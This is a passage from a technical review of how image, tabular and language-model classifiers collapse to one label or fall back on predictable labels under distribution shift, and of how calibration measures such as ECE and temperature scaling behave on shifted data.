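The researchers also intervened to limit the effect of the initial skew, which gives stronger evidence that the skew causes the collapse than four rows of a table alone. They weighted each image in inverse proportion to how often the network used its predicted label, so that common labels could no longer dominate the updates. Standard entropy minimisation had collapsed to about 50% accuracy on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, but none collapsed with the new weights. The researchers also tested whether a few images with unusually large effects on the parameters were destabilising the model, but leaving those images out did not prevent collapse.

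Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, observed the same failure in nearly all of the seven vision–language models they tested. These models choose the label whose text has features closest in direction to the image's. Blur, noise and other corruptions make the features of different images more alike. If all of them lie within a distance ε of one direction, the label closest to that direction receives an average probability of at least:

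1 − (K − 1) × exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

K is the number of labels, ρ is the winning label's lead over the runner-up, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the model turns similarities into probabilities. The bound applies when ρ exceeds 2ε. With 1,000 labels, a τ of 0.01 and a ρ that exceeds 2ε by 0.1, the bound is about 95%.

A second proof shows that once every image in a batch has the same top label, that label's average probability is at least exp(−L), where L is the average entropy of the predictions, measured with natural logarithms. If further adaptation lowers L to 0.1, the average probability must be at least 90%, and if L reaches zero, it must be 100%. A model that ignores its input can therefore minimise entropy perfectly.

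Anyone who runs such a system should count recent predictions separately from earlier ones. Nielen and colleagues warn that a model can label several thousand inputs sensibly and then collapse during the last thousand, while its running accuracy still looks acceptable. Averages over several sites can be just as misleading. Across all their hospital pairs, standard entropy minimisation raised the ResNet network's average accuracy slightly, from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though it had made the network useless for some pairs. (These figures give both classes equal weight.)

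### Models that score exactly the class share

Collapse also occurs without adaptation. Mattioli and colleagues studied classifiers that predict whether a working adult in the United States earned more than $50,000 in 2018. They turned each person's census record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into numbers called an embedding, and trained classifiers on the embeddings of Californians. They call a classifier collapsed on a test set if it gives everyone in the set the same label.

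Of 203 versions of one method, 125 collapsed or nearly collapsed in both California and Puerto Rico, labelling everyone or almost everyone a low earner. Low earners made up 62.0% of the Californian test set and 89.4% of the Puerto Rican one, so those were the collapsed classifiers' accuracies. In Puerto Rico, accuracy alone ranked them among the best models and made them seem to do much better than in California.

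The collapsed models also distorted a comparison between models. Researchers often plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, hoping to predict one from the other. In this plot, well over half of the points landed on the same spot. That raised the R² of the fitted line, a measure of how closely the points follow it, although the models that had not collapsed showed no linear relationship between the two accuracies. Counting the predicted labels before drawing the plot would have identified the points to remove.

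A match between accuracy and class share is good evidence of collapse if it recurs across datasets with different shares. One of the classifiers scored 81.9% in California with the embeddings it had learned from. The researchers then gave it embeddings of the same people from a different language model, and its accuracy fell to 62.02%, the share of low earners. Its accuracy also matched that share to within about a hundredth of a percentage point in five other places, where the share ranged from 61% to 89%. A classifier that responds to its inputs is very unlikely to match the share that closely in all six places.

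A single near-match is much weaker evidence. Mattioli and colleagues checked the confusion matrices of some models whose accuracy in Alabama was close to the class share and found that these models had not collapsed.

The boundary between a collapse and a severe skew is partly arbitrary. To identify near-collapse, the researchers add the share of high earners labelled "high" to the share of low earners labelled "high", and usually require a total below 0.1. One classifier did not qualify in Alaska because its total was 0.14. Yet it labelled only 206 of 3,546 people high earners, when 1,371 were. Even if all 206 labels had been correct, it would have found only 15% of the high earners, and it actually found 13%. For someone who needs to find high earners, this classifier is hardly better than a collapsed one, and comparing the predicted and true shares of high earners shows this without a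 cut-off.

### When a skewed count is correct

All the limits above depend on knowing the true share of each class, and a skewed count may reflect skewed data. A tissue classifier that labels 15% of patches as tumour is failing badly if half of them are tumours, but it may be perfect if 15% are. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) tries to estimate the true shares from a classifier's outputs, but it assumes pure label shift, where only the shares change. Fog or a new scanner violates this assumption because it also changes how each class looks.

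Kang and Guo explain that a model's average prediction mixes the true class shares with the bias that the corruption introduces. When they used this average to estimate the true shares and guide adaptation, accuracy fell sharply. They got better results by estimating the shares from only the order in which the model ranks the labels for each image, then moving the estimates closer to equality. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the corruption affects the rankings too.

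Corrections that assume balanced classes have the opposite weakness. The weights that prevented collapse in the hospital data push the model towards using all labels equally. With this correction, one network tested by Nielen and colleagues was 65% accurate when each batch of photographs mixed the classes, but 56% accurate when each batch came mostly from a single class.

The count can also be combined with other warning signs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns models for tabular data, adds a signal of prediction collapse to a measure of how far the features have moved, because features can move a long way without harming accuracy. Its mathematical guarantee depends on the assumption that the model's confidence in the label it collapses to matches how common that class is among the shifted labels.

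Even when a count of predicted labels reliably shows that something is wrong, it often can't identify which classes suffer. The fog count shows that the model labeled a quarter of the images "geyser", but not which classes those images came from. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested whether measurements on familiar data could predict which classes a model would handle badly when it moved from photographs to sketches. The correlations were only 0.06 to 0.19. The paper concludes that nobody can identify the classes at risk without labels from the new data.

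The best source for the true shares is usually outside the classifier, such as hospital records, last year's audit, or a random hand-labelled sample. Where none exists, one can apply the suspected distortion to labelled data with known class shares, as in the noise experiments, and count the predictions. Any difference from the known shares must come from the classifier. This works for fog or pixel noise, which are easy to simulate, but less well for a new hospital whose images differ in ways nobody has identified.

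A rougher check needs only two groups of inputs that should have different shares of each label. Suppose a tumour classifier flags 2% of patches at a new hospital, and the staff don't know the true share. They can run it separately on tissue from patients with confirmed cancer and from patients without cancer. If it flags about 2% in both groups, it isn't responding to the disease, so the low count isn't evidence of a healthy population.

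## Predicting which label a failing classifier falls back on

Counting predicted labels reveals a collapse only after it has happened. People deploying a classifier would rather know beforehand which label it will give to inputs it can no longer tell apart, because a tumour detector that falls back on "normal" does different harm from one that falls back on "tumour". The label mix of the training data can predict the fallback label in some settings but not in others, and the failures help identify what else to check.

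### The optimal constant solution

In work presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that a network's outputs drift towards one fixed value as its inputs become less like the training data. They call this value the optimal constant solution. It is the output that gives the lowest average training loss for a network that ignores its input:

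f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ are their labels, and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the correct label a probability of p. If a share b of the training examples is positive and the network gives every input the score p, its average loss is:

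−b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = b, so the optimal constant score is the base rate of the training data. With more than two classes, it is the list of each class's share of the training data.

The fallback label depends on both the constant score and the decision threshold. If 30% of the training examples are positive, the constant score is 0.3. The classifier then labels every input negative at a threshold of 0.5 and positive at a threshold of 0.2. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more positives may therefore also reverse the fallback label.

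Developers often repeat rare examples or give them more weight, so the relevant class shares are those in the loss after these adjustments. If 10% of examples are positive and each positive one counts nine times, the constant score is 0.5, and the training mix no longer favours either label.

The constant depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average of the training labels. A network that predicts a person's age and a margin of uncertainty from a photograph should drift towards the average age in its training data, with a wide margin.

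Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including everyday photographs, images of skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The shifts ranged from added noise to sketches of the same objects and patients from another country. To measure each shift, the researchers trained a simple model to tell the training inputs from the new ones. It scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. They then measured how far the network's outputs were from the constant solution. The outputs were closer to the constant solution when the new inputs were easier to tell apart from the training inputs. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three losses.

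The networks that predicted a margin of uncertainty gave larger margins as the shift grew. This can't be explained more simply by all outputs shrinking towards zero on strange inputs, though such shrinking would also produce even probabilities when the classes are balanced.

### How unfamiliar inputs lose their influence

A typical network layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The biases are the same for every input. The explanation that Kang and colleagues offer has four steps:

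1. During training, the weights of each layer come to respond mainly to a few directions, the ones along which the features of training inputs lie.
2. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result.
3. The same thing happens at later layers, and the signal from the input fades.
4. The biases then make up most of the output, and their combined effect is close to the optimal constant solution.

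To illustrate the second step, suppose the weight vector is (3, 0) and two inputs have feature vectors of length 2. The familiar input has features (2, 0), and their dot product with the weights is 6. The unfamiliar input has features (0.5, 1.94), which give a dot product of 1.5. A bias of 1 then makes up a seventh of the total for the familiar input but two fifths for the unfamiliar one.

The researchers measured these steps in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of ten kinds of object. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, the features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller part of the features lay in the directions that the weights respond to. The output they calculated for zero features at a late layer was close to the constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, followed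 the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions. The pattern also held in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. These results are correlational, because the experiments did not change the size of the features directly to see whether the outputs followed.

The accompanying theory covers a simplified case with two classes, an idealised form of training, and deep networks that have no biases except, in one version, at the end. In such networks, training pushes each layer's weights towards responding to a single direction. Kang and colleagues prove that if an input's features have little component in that direction at any layer, the final output must be small. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually have little component in that direction.

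They also prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. If these hard examples have the same class mix as the whole training set, the bias approximates the constant solution. If most of them belong to one class, the bias should lean towards that class, whatever the overall mix.

### Where outputs move away from the constant

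Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which are altered to cause errors. The researchers changed the pixels of handwritten digits in the direction that most increased the loss. The altered digits were easy to tell from ordinary ones, but the network's outputs were further from the constant for altered digits than for ordinary ones. The features had grown instead of shrinking, perhaps because the attack aligned them with the weights. A forecast from the training mix is therefore of little use for inputs chosen by an attacker.

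The other exception was a network that predicted age from faces. Blurring the photographs moved its outputs towards the constant, as expected, but adding noise by scattering extreme pixel values over them moved its outputs away, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, and the noise added texture.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than the general trend suggests. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only the shifted examples that the model got wrong. Wrong answers tend to be less confident, so this selection alone could bring the average output closer to the constant. The paper also acknowledges that the distance measure is informative only when the datasets have similar class mixes.

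Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept that predictions drift to a constant in networks with many inputs, normalisation layers and outputs that must add up to 1, but found different behaviour in a network with few inputs and an unbounded output. They trained a common type of network, whose output is made of straight-line pieces, on the function x² between −3 and 3. Beyond 3 its output continued in a straight line. It predicted about 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36, and the gap keeps growing further out. They consider the drift to a constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wild one.

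The raw scores behind a classifier's probabilities can grow without limit, even though the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Hein and others, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found that piecewise-linear networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Suppose a medical classifier's log-odds of "high risk" rise by 0.1 for each unit of a blood measurement. A misplaced decimal point that adds 90 units raises the log-odds by 9, which moves a probability of 0.1 to 0.999. In this example, the classifier falls back on whichever label the error pushes it toward.

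Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found both patterns in one dataset. They damaged census records in various ways and had five models predict whether each person had a high income. Deleting values often pushed predictions towards the majority class, as the constant solution would suggest. Multiplying numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 could push them the other way, probably because deletion removes evidence whereas multiplication creates false evidence, such as enormous investment gains.

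### Even probabilities can still produce one label

The noise experiments with image classifiers seem to contradict the constant solution. Geirhos and colleagues observed that the labels their networks favoured under noise did not match how common the categories were in the training data. They remarked that falling back on those frequencies would have been a sensible response to a missing signal.

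The two findings may be compatible, because Kang and colleagues measured probabilities, while Geirhos and colleagues counted which labels had the highest probability. Neither group tested the inference that follows.

Take a classifier with ten equally common classes. The constant solution gives each of them 10%. Suppose that on noisy images the raw scores are all equal except for one class, "bottle", which is ahead by 0.1. Its probability is then:

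e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 9) = 10.9%

The other nine classes get 9.9% each. By the measure Kang and colleagues use for classifiers, this prediction is about 0.0005 from the constant solution, compared with 2.3 for a fully confident prediction. The probabilities have almost exactly reverted to the training mix, yet the classifier still labels every image "bottle".

Real scores vary from image to image, so the effect of the lead depends on its size relative to this variation. If each class's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, "bottle" still gets over 90% of the labels. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it gets only about 16%. The average probabilities are close to even in both cases, so they can't show whether the labels have collapsed.

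In an earlier result, labels drawn at random in proportion to the networks' probabilities were spread more evenly than the chosen labels. This fits the account above but doesn't show that the probabilities were nearly equal.

Another result rules out the simplest version. If the biases alone supplied the lead, a network would favour the same label under every distortion, because its biases don't change. Since the networks' favourites did change from one distortion to another, the distortion must contribute something of its own. In the last layer of an ordinary network, the score of class c is a bias β_c plus the product of the class's weights w_c and the image's features. If a distortion gives all images a shared feature component v, each class has a fixed offset:

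offset of class c = β_c + w_c · v

Once the differences between images have faded, the classifier assigns every image to the class with the largest offset. If v is close to zero, only the biases matter, and the constant solution predicts the label well. If v is large, the distortion itself determines the label.

A network can also favour one class for reasons unrelated to the labels. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that a network's structure can make it assign every input to the same class before any training. The effect depends on how the data is preprocessed and on design choices such as the network's depth. The result applies to untrained networks and does not establish how much of this preference survives training.

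On this account, the training mix should be a more reliable guide when one class is much more common than the rest. At the constant solution, the most common class leads the runner-up by the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. A small offset can't overturn the lead of 2.2 that comes from shares of 90% and 10%, but it could overturn the lead of 0.09 that comes from shares of 12% and 11%. The census classifiers that collapsed to "low earner" fit this pattern, because low earners were a clear majority in the Californian data.

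### Shifts that resemble a class

If the distortion influences which label the classifier falls back on, that label may be a class that the distorted inputs resemble. Nielen and colleagues suggest this is why a network labelled foggy photographs "geyser", since fog looks like steam.

Islam and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at three strengths to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten equally common classes, and collected labels from four models. They use the term "attractor classes" for labels that models give to images from many other classes. The kind of corruption determined which labels became more common, with its strength determining the size of the increase. Strong noise often increased the share of images labelled "frog", and blur often increased the share labelled "cat". For handwritten digits, extreme pixels and changes in brightness tended to shift labels towards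 8, and rotation towards 2.

Individual images suggest why. Stray white pixels fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. In a low-contrast photograph, the details of a dog's fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could be a cat's. Such explanations are much easier to find once the favoured label is known, though, and few people would have predicted "frog" from a description of pixel noise. The same corruption can also have different effects on different datasets. Changing the brightness hardly affected the label shares for the photographs but concentrated those for the digits on a few classes. The reported shares also combine the models' predictions, so we can't tell from them whether each model favoured the same label.

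*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of the features to predict which labels a vision–language model favours. These models match images to the text of each label, and their image and text features usually form two separate clusters. Engineers sometimes shift the clusters together to try to improve the matches, and the paper examines what happens when they shift them too far.

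Let g be the difference between the average image features and the average text features. The correction subtracts αg from each image's features x and adds αg to each label's text features t_c, where α sets the strength. The matching score becomes:

(x − αg) · (t_c + αg) = x · t_c + α x · g − α g · t_c − α² g · g

For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for all labels. The third term, −α g · t_c, differs between labels but not between images, so it is a fixed offset of the kind described above.

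Across ten datasets, labels with larger offsets received more predictions after a strong correction, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. At the settings with the lowest accuracy, 33,804 predictions had changed from right to wrong, and on average five labels received 67% of these changed predictions in each dataset. Sato and colleagues found better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone when they subtracted the offsets from the scores. The predictions became less concentrated in every dataset, and most datasets regained some of the lost accuracy.

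The experiment created the offsets by changing the features of ordinary images. If fog or a new camera added a shared component v to every image's features, the algebra would be the same, and each label's score would change by v · t_c. One could estimate v without labels by subtracting the average features of familiar images from those of the shifted ones. This extension is untested, and it assumes that the two sets have similar class mixes and that the shift affects all classes alike.

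### Rare classes and their common neighbours

The fallback can also differ from class to class. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained a network to recognise 48 kinds of animal in photographs from automatic cameras in North America. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out photographs from the same collection, many of which were nearly identical to training images. It was 52.6% accurate on one independent collection containing nine of the less common classes, and recognised none of the 63 horses or 427 wild turkeys there.

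| Label given | Share of horses | Share of wild turkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cow | 44.4% | 3.5% |
| Red deer | 30.2% | 4.4% |
| Unidentified bird | 1.6% | 45.2% |
| Wild boar | 0% | 26.5% |

Cows, red deer and wild boar were all common in the training data. Liu and Burghardt attribute the errors to the network defaulting to common classes when an image shows an unfamiliar view, such as part of an animal at night.

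The training mix can't be the whole explanation, however. The network labelled nearly half the horses "cow" but hardly any of the turkeys, whereas a network that had lost all information about its inputs would have treated the two alike. It could still distinguish a large mammal from a bird, and it seems to have chosen a common class among those that looked similar. Cows also made up only about 12% of the training data, far less than their share of the labels given to horses. They had been more than half of the original collection, but the researchers capped each class at 100,000 images.

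A class's rarity did not reliably predict failure either. Coyotes were also among the less common classes, yet the network recognised 88% of them. Wild boar was a common class, but in another collection, from Missouri, the network got only 0.05% of the wild boar right and labelled them mostly as red deer. Elsewhere, wild boar had been the network's fallback label for turkeys.

When a classifier fails on a rare class, the best prediction is that it will choose a common class that resembles the rare one under the new conditions. The overall figures may barely change when this happens, as with the African elephants in the previous section.

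### Setting the fallback by design

Because the constant solution depends on the loss, a developer can choose a loss whose constant solution is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with classifiers that could abstain from giving a label. The rewards were +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each action and had it take the action with the highest predicted reward.

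With ten equally common classes, a network that ignores its input will be right one time in ten whichever label it picks. Its constant prediction for each label is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, so a network that has drifted to the constant solution abstains. A standard classifier trained on the same ten classes never abstains, because its training labels are always classes. Its constant solution assigns 10% probability to each class and none to abstention, so it still picks a class and gets an average reward of −3.5.

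On four datasets, the reward predictor and the standard classifier earned similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the standard classifier. Kang and colleagues built a reference system that used labelled examples of the shifted data to decide when to abstain. The reward predictor came much closer to this system's performance than the standard classifier did. The researchers do not present the method as the best available way to abstain. It depends on outputs drifting towards the constant, which may not happen with adversarial inputs.

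The class mix can also keep the network from abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. With the same rewards, always predicting a class with share s gives an average reward of s − 4(1 − s), or 5s − 4. This exceeds the zero reward for abstaining when s is above 80%. If 90% of the training cases are harmless, always predicting "harmless" gives an average reward of 0.5, so the network would label unfamiliar inputs harmless. Raising the penalty for missing a dangerous case to 20 lowers that average to 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, and abstaining becomes the better choice again.

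For language models, the labels of the hard training examples matter most. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general language model to a task. Some fine-tuning examples ask about things the model doesn't know. The model can't learn a general way to answer them, but it can lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually have. They hypothesized that the model would then give the same answers to other questions it knows nothing about.

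In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. In both copies' training data, the answers to familiar questions were split evenly among the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions included all four letters for the first copy, but were split evenly between B and C for the second. As new questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even split among the four letters, and the second copy's approached half B and half C.

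In a further experiment with trivia questions, a model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions if the unfamiliar training examples had that answer. When the researchers instead gave that answer to the same number of randomly chosen examples, the model gave it about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Since the number of "I don't know" examples was the same, the difference came from which questions had that answer.

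Rewards had a similar effect when the researchers trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options was worth −1.75 points on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3). On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed when abstaining also carried a 3-point penalty, and increasingly abstained when it carried none.

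The researchers also trained models to judge whether an answer was correct, which is a two-class problem. In every case, half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were incorrect. When the unfamiliar training examples all had the same label, whether "correct" or "incorrect", the models drifted towards that label on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, a guard model whose unfamiliar training examples were mostly safe would probably default to "safe", even if its training set as a whole was balanced. The test questions in these experiments were in the same style as the training questions, so an input in an unfamiliar format could have a different effect.

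### A checklist for forecasting the fallback label

The following checks start with calculations anyone can do on paper and end with tests that require access to the model. When they disagree, the tests on distorted data in steps 4 and 5 should count for more than the calculations, because they run the actual classifier under a shift close to the real one.

1. **Find the class shares that the loss used**, after any resampling or weighting. With two classes, compare the positive share with the threshold. If the share is higher, the constant solution predicts "positive" for everything.
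2. **Compare the two most common classes.** If one is several times as common as the other, it is a reasonable first forecast. If their shares are close, the training mix doesn't identify the fallback. For a fine-tuned language model, use the labels of the examples that the original model could not answer.
3. **Remove the signal.** Set the features at a late layer to zero, or give the classifier blank images or empty records, and see which label it chooses. Repeat this with copies trained from different random starting points, if there are any. If the label changes between copies, it probably depends on small accidental offsets.
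4. **Apply each expected distortion** to familiar data with known class shares, at several strengths, and count the labels separately for each. A label whose share keeps growing with the strength is the likely fallback for that distortion.
5. **Test extreme and missing numbers separately.** Delete values in one test and multiply them by 10 or 1,000 in another, since the two can push predictions in opposite directions.
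6. **Estimate the shared offset** if unlabelled shifted data are available but the shift is hard to imitate. Subtract the average features of the familiar data from those of the shifted data, and calculate which class's score this difference raises most. Treat the result as a hint, because the method is untested on shifted inputs.
7. **Check important rare classes one at a time.** List the common classes that each resembles, then test it with partial views, poor light or whatever else the new setting will bring.
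8. **Decide whether the forecast label is an acceptable default.** If it isn't, change the threshold, the class weights or the rewards, or add an option to abstain, and then repeat steps 3 to 5. Adding the option is not enough if one class is so common that guessing it still has the highest constant reward.

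## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

Forecasting a fallback label takes knowledge of the training data or access to the model. Someone who has only the classifier's outputs can still compare its confidence with its accuracy, provided the outputs include scores and there is an accuracy figure or some labels. On familiar data, a well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. If its confidence is still 90% on shifted data but it is right only half the time, its scores overstate its accuracy, and anyone who relies on them will trust wrong answers. This comparison is better at showing that a classifier is failing than at showing which errors it makes.

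### Calibration for the chosen label and for each class

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, but there is more than one way to make that precise. The usual definition, which Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, call top-label calibration, concerns only the label the classifier chooses. Among all predictions with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct:

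P(chosen label is correct | confidence = c) = c

Calibration for each class also covers the labels that the classifier didn't choose. Among all the cases to which it gives a 20% probability of being a tumour, 20% should be tumours:

P(true label is k | probability given to k = p) = p

A classifier can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose it labels half of its cases "tumour" and half "normal", always with 80% confidence. The tumour labels are right 70% of the time and the normal labels 90% of the time, so 80% of all labels are right and confidence matches accuracy. But the average predicted probability of a tumour is 50% (half the cases at 80% and half at 20%), while only 40% of the cases are tumours. The classifier overestimates how common tumours are and makes three times as many false alarms as misses.

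The strictest definition, joint calibration, covers the whole list of class probabilities at once and implies the other two. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that it is hard to test because samples are limited, so researchers mostly test only the probability of the label the classifier chooses.

To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

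ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The table shows the calculation for a made-up example with 1,000 predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 200 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 60–80% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
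| 80–100% | 500 | 92% | 70% | 22 points | 11 points |

The last column adds up to 15 points, usually written as an ECE of 0.15. Overall, mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 65%, a difference of only 13 points, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets overconfidence in the other two. ECE can't be smaller than that overall difference, so the two averages alone give a lower bound on it.

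ECE depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Overconfidence and underconfidence within one wide bin cancel out, which lowers ECE. If each bin holds only a few predictions, accuracy will differ from confidence by chance, which raises ECE.

### What calibration on the shifted data would imply

If a classifier is calibrated for its chosen labels, its mean confidence equals its accuracy. For example, 400 predictions at 60% confidence and 600 at 90% should include 240 + 540 = 780 correct ones, so accuracy and mean confidence are both 78%. Methods that estimate accuracy from confidence alone, covered later, rely on this equality. Similarly, if the probabilities for each class are calibrated, the mean probability of a class equals its true share of the data.

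Together, these two facts set a minimum for accuracy. Let m be the most common true label in the shifted data and b_m its share. For every input, the classifier's confidence is its highest class probability, so it is at least as high as the probability it gives to m. The same must hold for the averages:

accuracy = mean confidence ≥ mean probability of m = b_m

A calibrated classifier therefore can't have an accuracy below the share of the commonest true label. If 70% of the requests in a shifted test are safe and a filter's accuracy is 55%, the filter is miscalibrated on those data, and nobody needs to see a single score to know it. Either its confidence is too high, or it underestimates how common safe requests are, or both. The algebra also gives a minimum size for the problem:

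(mean confidence − accuracy) + (b_m − mean probability of m) ≥ b_m − accuracy

In the example, the two errors must add up to at least 15 percentage points.

The proof assumes that the classifier chooses its most probable label. A hospital that wants to catch nearly every tumour might instead flag every patient who scores above 0.05. If 10% of patients have tumours and the classifier gives everyone a score of 0.1, its scores are calibrated, but it flags everyone and is 10% accurate. A reader should therefore check the threshold before drawing the conclusion. A shortfall of a few points on a small test can also be due to chance.

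Passing the test proves very little. With 16 equally common classes, the minimum is 6.25%, and the image networks that labelled most noisy photographs "bottle" scored about that. Calibration doesn't rule out collapse either. A classifier with no information about its inputs is perfectly calibrated if it predicts the base rates for every input. It then always chooses the most common label, so its accuracy equals that label's share of the data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes such predictions as perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

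But the base rates have to match those of the shifted data. Suppose one of the collapsed income classifiers gave everyone a 62% probability of being a low earner. It would be calibrated in California, where 62.0% of the test set were low earners, and underconfident by 27 points in Puerto Rico, where 89.4% were. Similarly, a network whose outputs drift towards the class shares in its training data stays calibrated only if the new data have the same shares.

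Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises a lack of information. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. On a test with two equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a perfect one scores 0, although both have an ECE of 0.

### Temperature scaling changes confidence but not labels

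Engineers usually correct poor calibration by temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z_k for each class, exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total to get probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one positive number, T:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all classes j. Engineers choose T by minimising the loss −ln p on labelled data held out from training, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) describes. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% when T is 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% when T is 2.

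Dividing the raw scores by a positive number T doesn't change which one is highest, so the classifier chooses the same label for every input. Its accuracy, label counts and confusion matrix stay the same. If it missed every dangerous request before, it still does, though with less confidence when T is above 1. With two classes, labels can change if the threshold isn't 0.5. For example, when T is 2, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which crosses a threshold of 0.2. But the cases stay in the same order, so moving the threshold instead would produce the same labels.

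Adjusting T cannot correct all miscalibration. With two classes, the more probable label always has a probability of at least 50%, so a classifier with 40% accuracy stays overconfident by at least 10 percentage points however high T is.

The bigger limitation is that people normally fit T to familiar data. If the classifier is only slightly overconfident on that data, the correction is small, and it stays small when a shift makes the overconfidence severe. Dogah points out another hidden assumption, that each case has one correct label. When people disagree about the answer, a T fitted to the majority label leaves the model too confident. In Dogah's tests, matching the spread of human judgements required a T about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for a task about the meaning of sentences.

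### How confidence behaves under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran an early, large comparison of calibration methods on shifted data. They distorted two datasets of photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. In a dataset of online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset. Each ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

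| Shifted data | Ordinary network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling generally improved calibration on the photographs, but much of the benefit disappeared under severe distortion. On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the temperature-scaled network had an expected calibration error of 0.18 or more. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

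Some newer image models start with the opposite error. Hekler and colleagues compared three recent designs with three earlier ones and found the recent ones underconfident on familiar photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, whereas an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. When the researchers distorted the photographs, the recent models' ECE fell, because shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy and this cancelled some of the original underconfidence.

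ECE can therefore fall even as a model makes more errors. For example, a model might have 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on clear photographs, but 70% for both on blurred ones. It is better calibrated on the blurred photographs, even though its error rate on them is more than twice as high.

This also explains how recalibration can make calibration worse. An underconfident model needs a T below 1, which raises its confidence, and on shifted data the higher confidence may be unwarranted. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the recent models, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of distortion. The pattern didn't hold for photographs of skin lesions, however. When Hekler and colleagues retrained models on these photographs and distorted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error, even for the recent designs.

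Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* The shifts were mostly natural, such as new mammography scanners, hospitals with different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of the pretrained ones did best. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data helped, even when the task was reading medical scans, but it often made calibration worse on familiar data.

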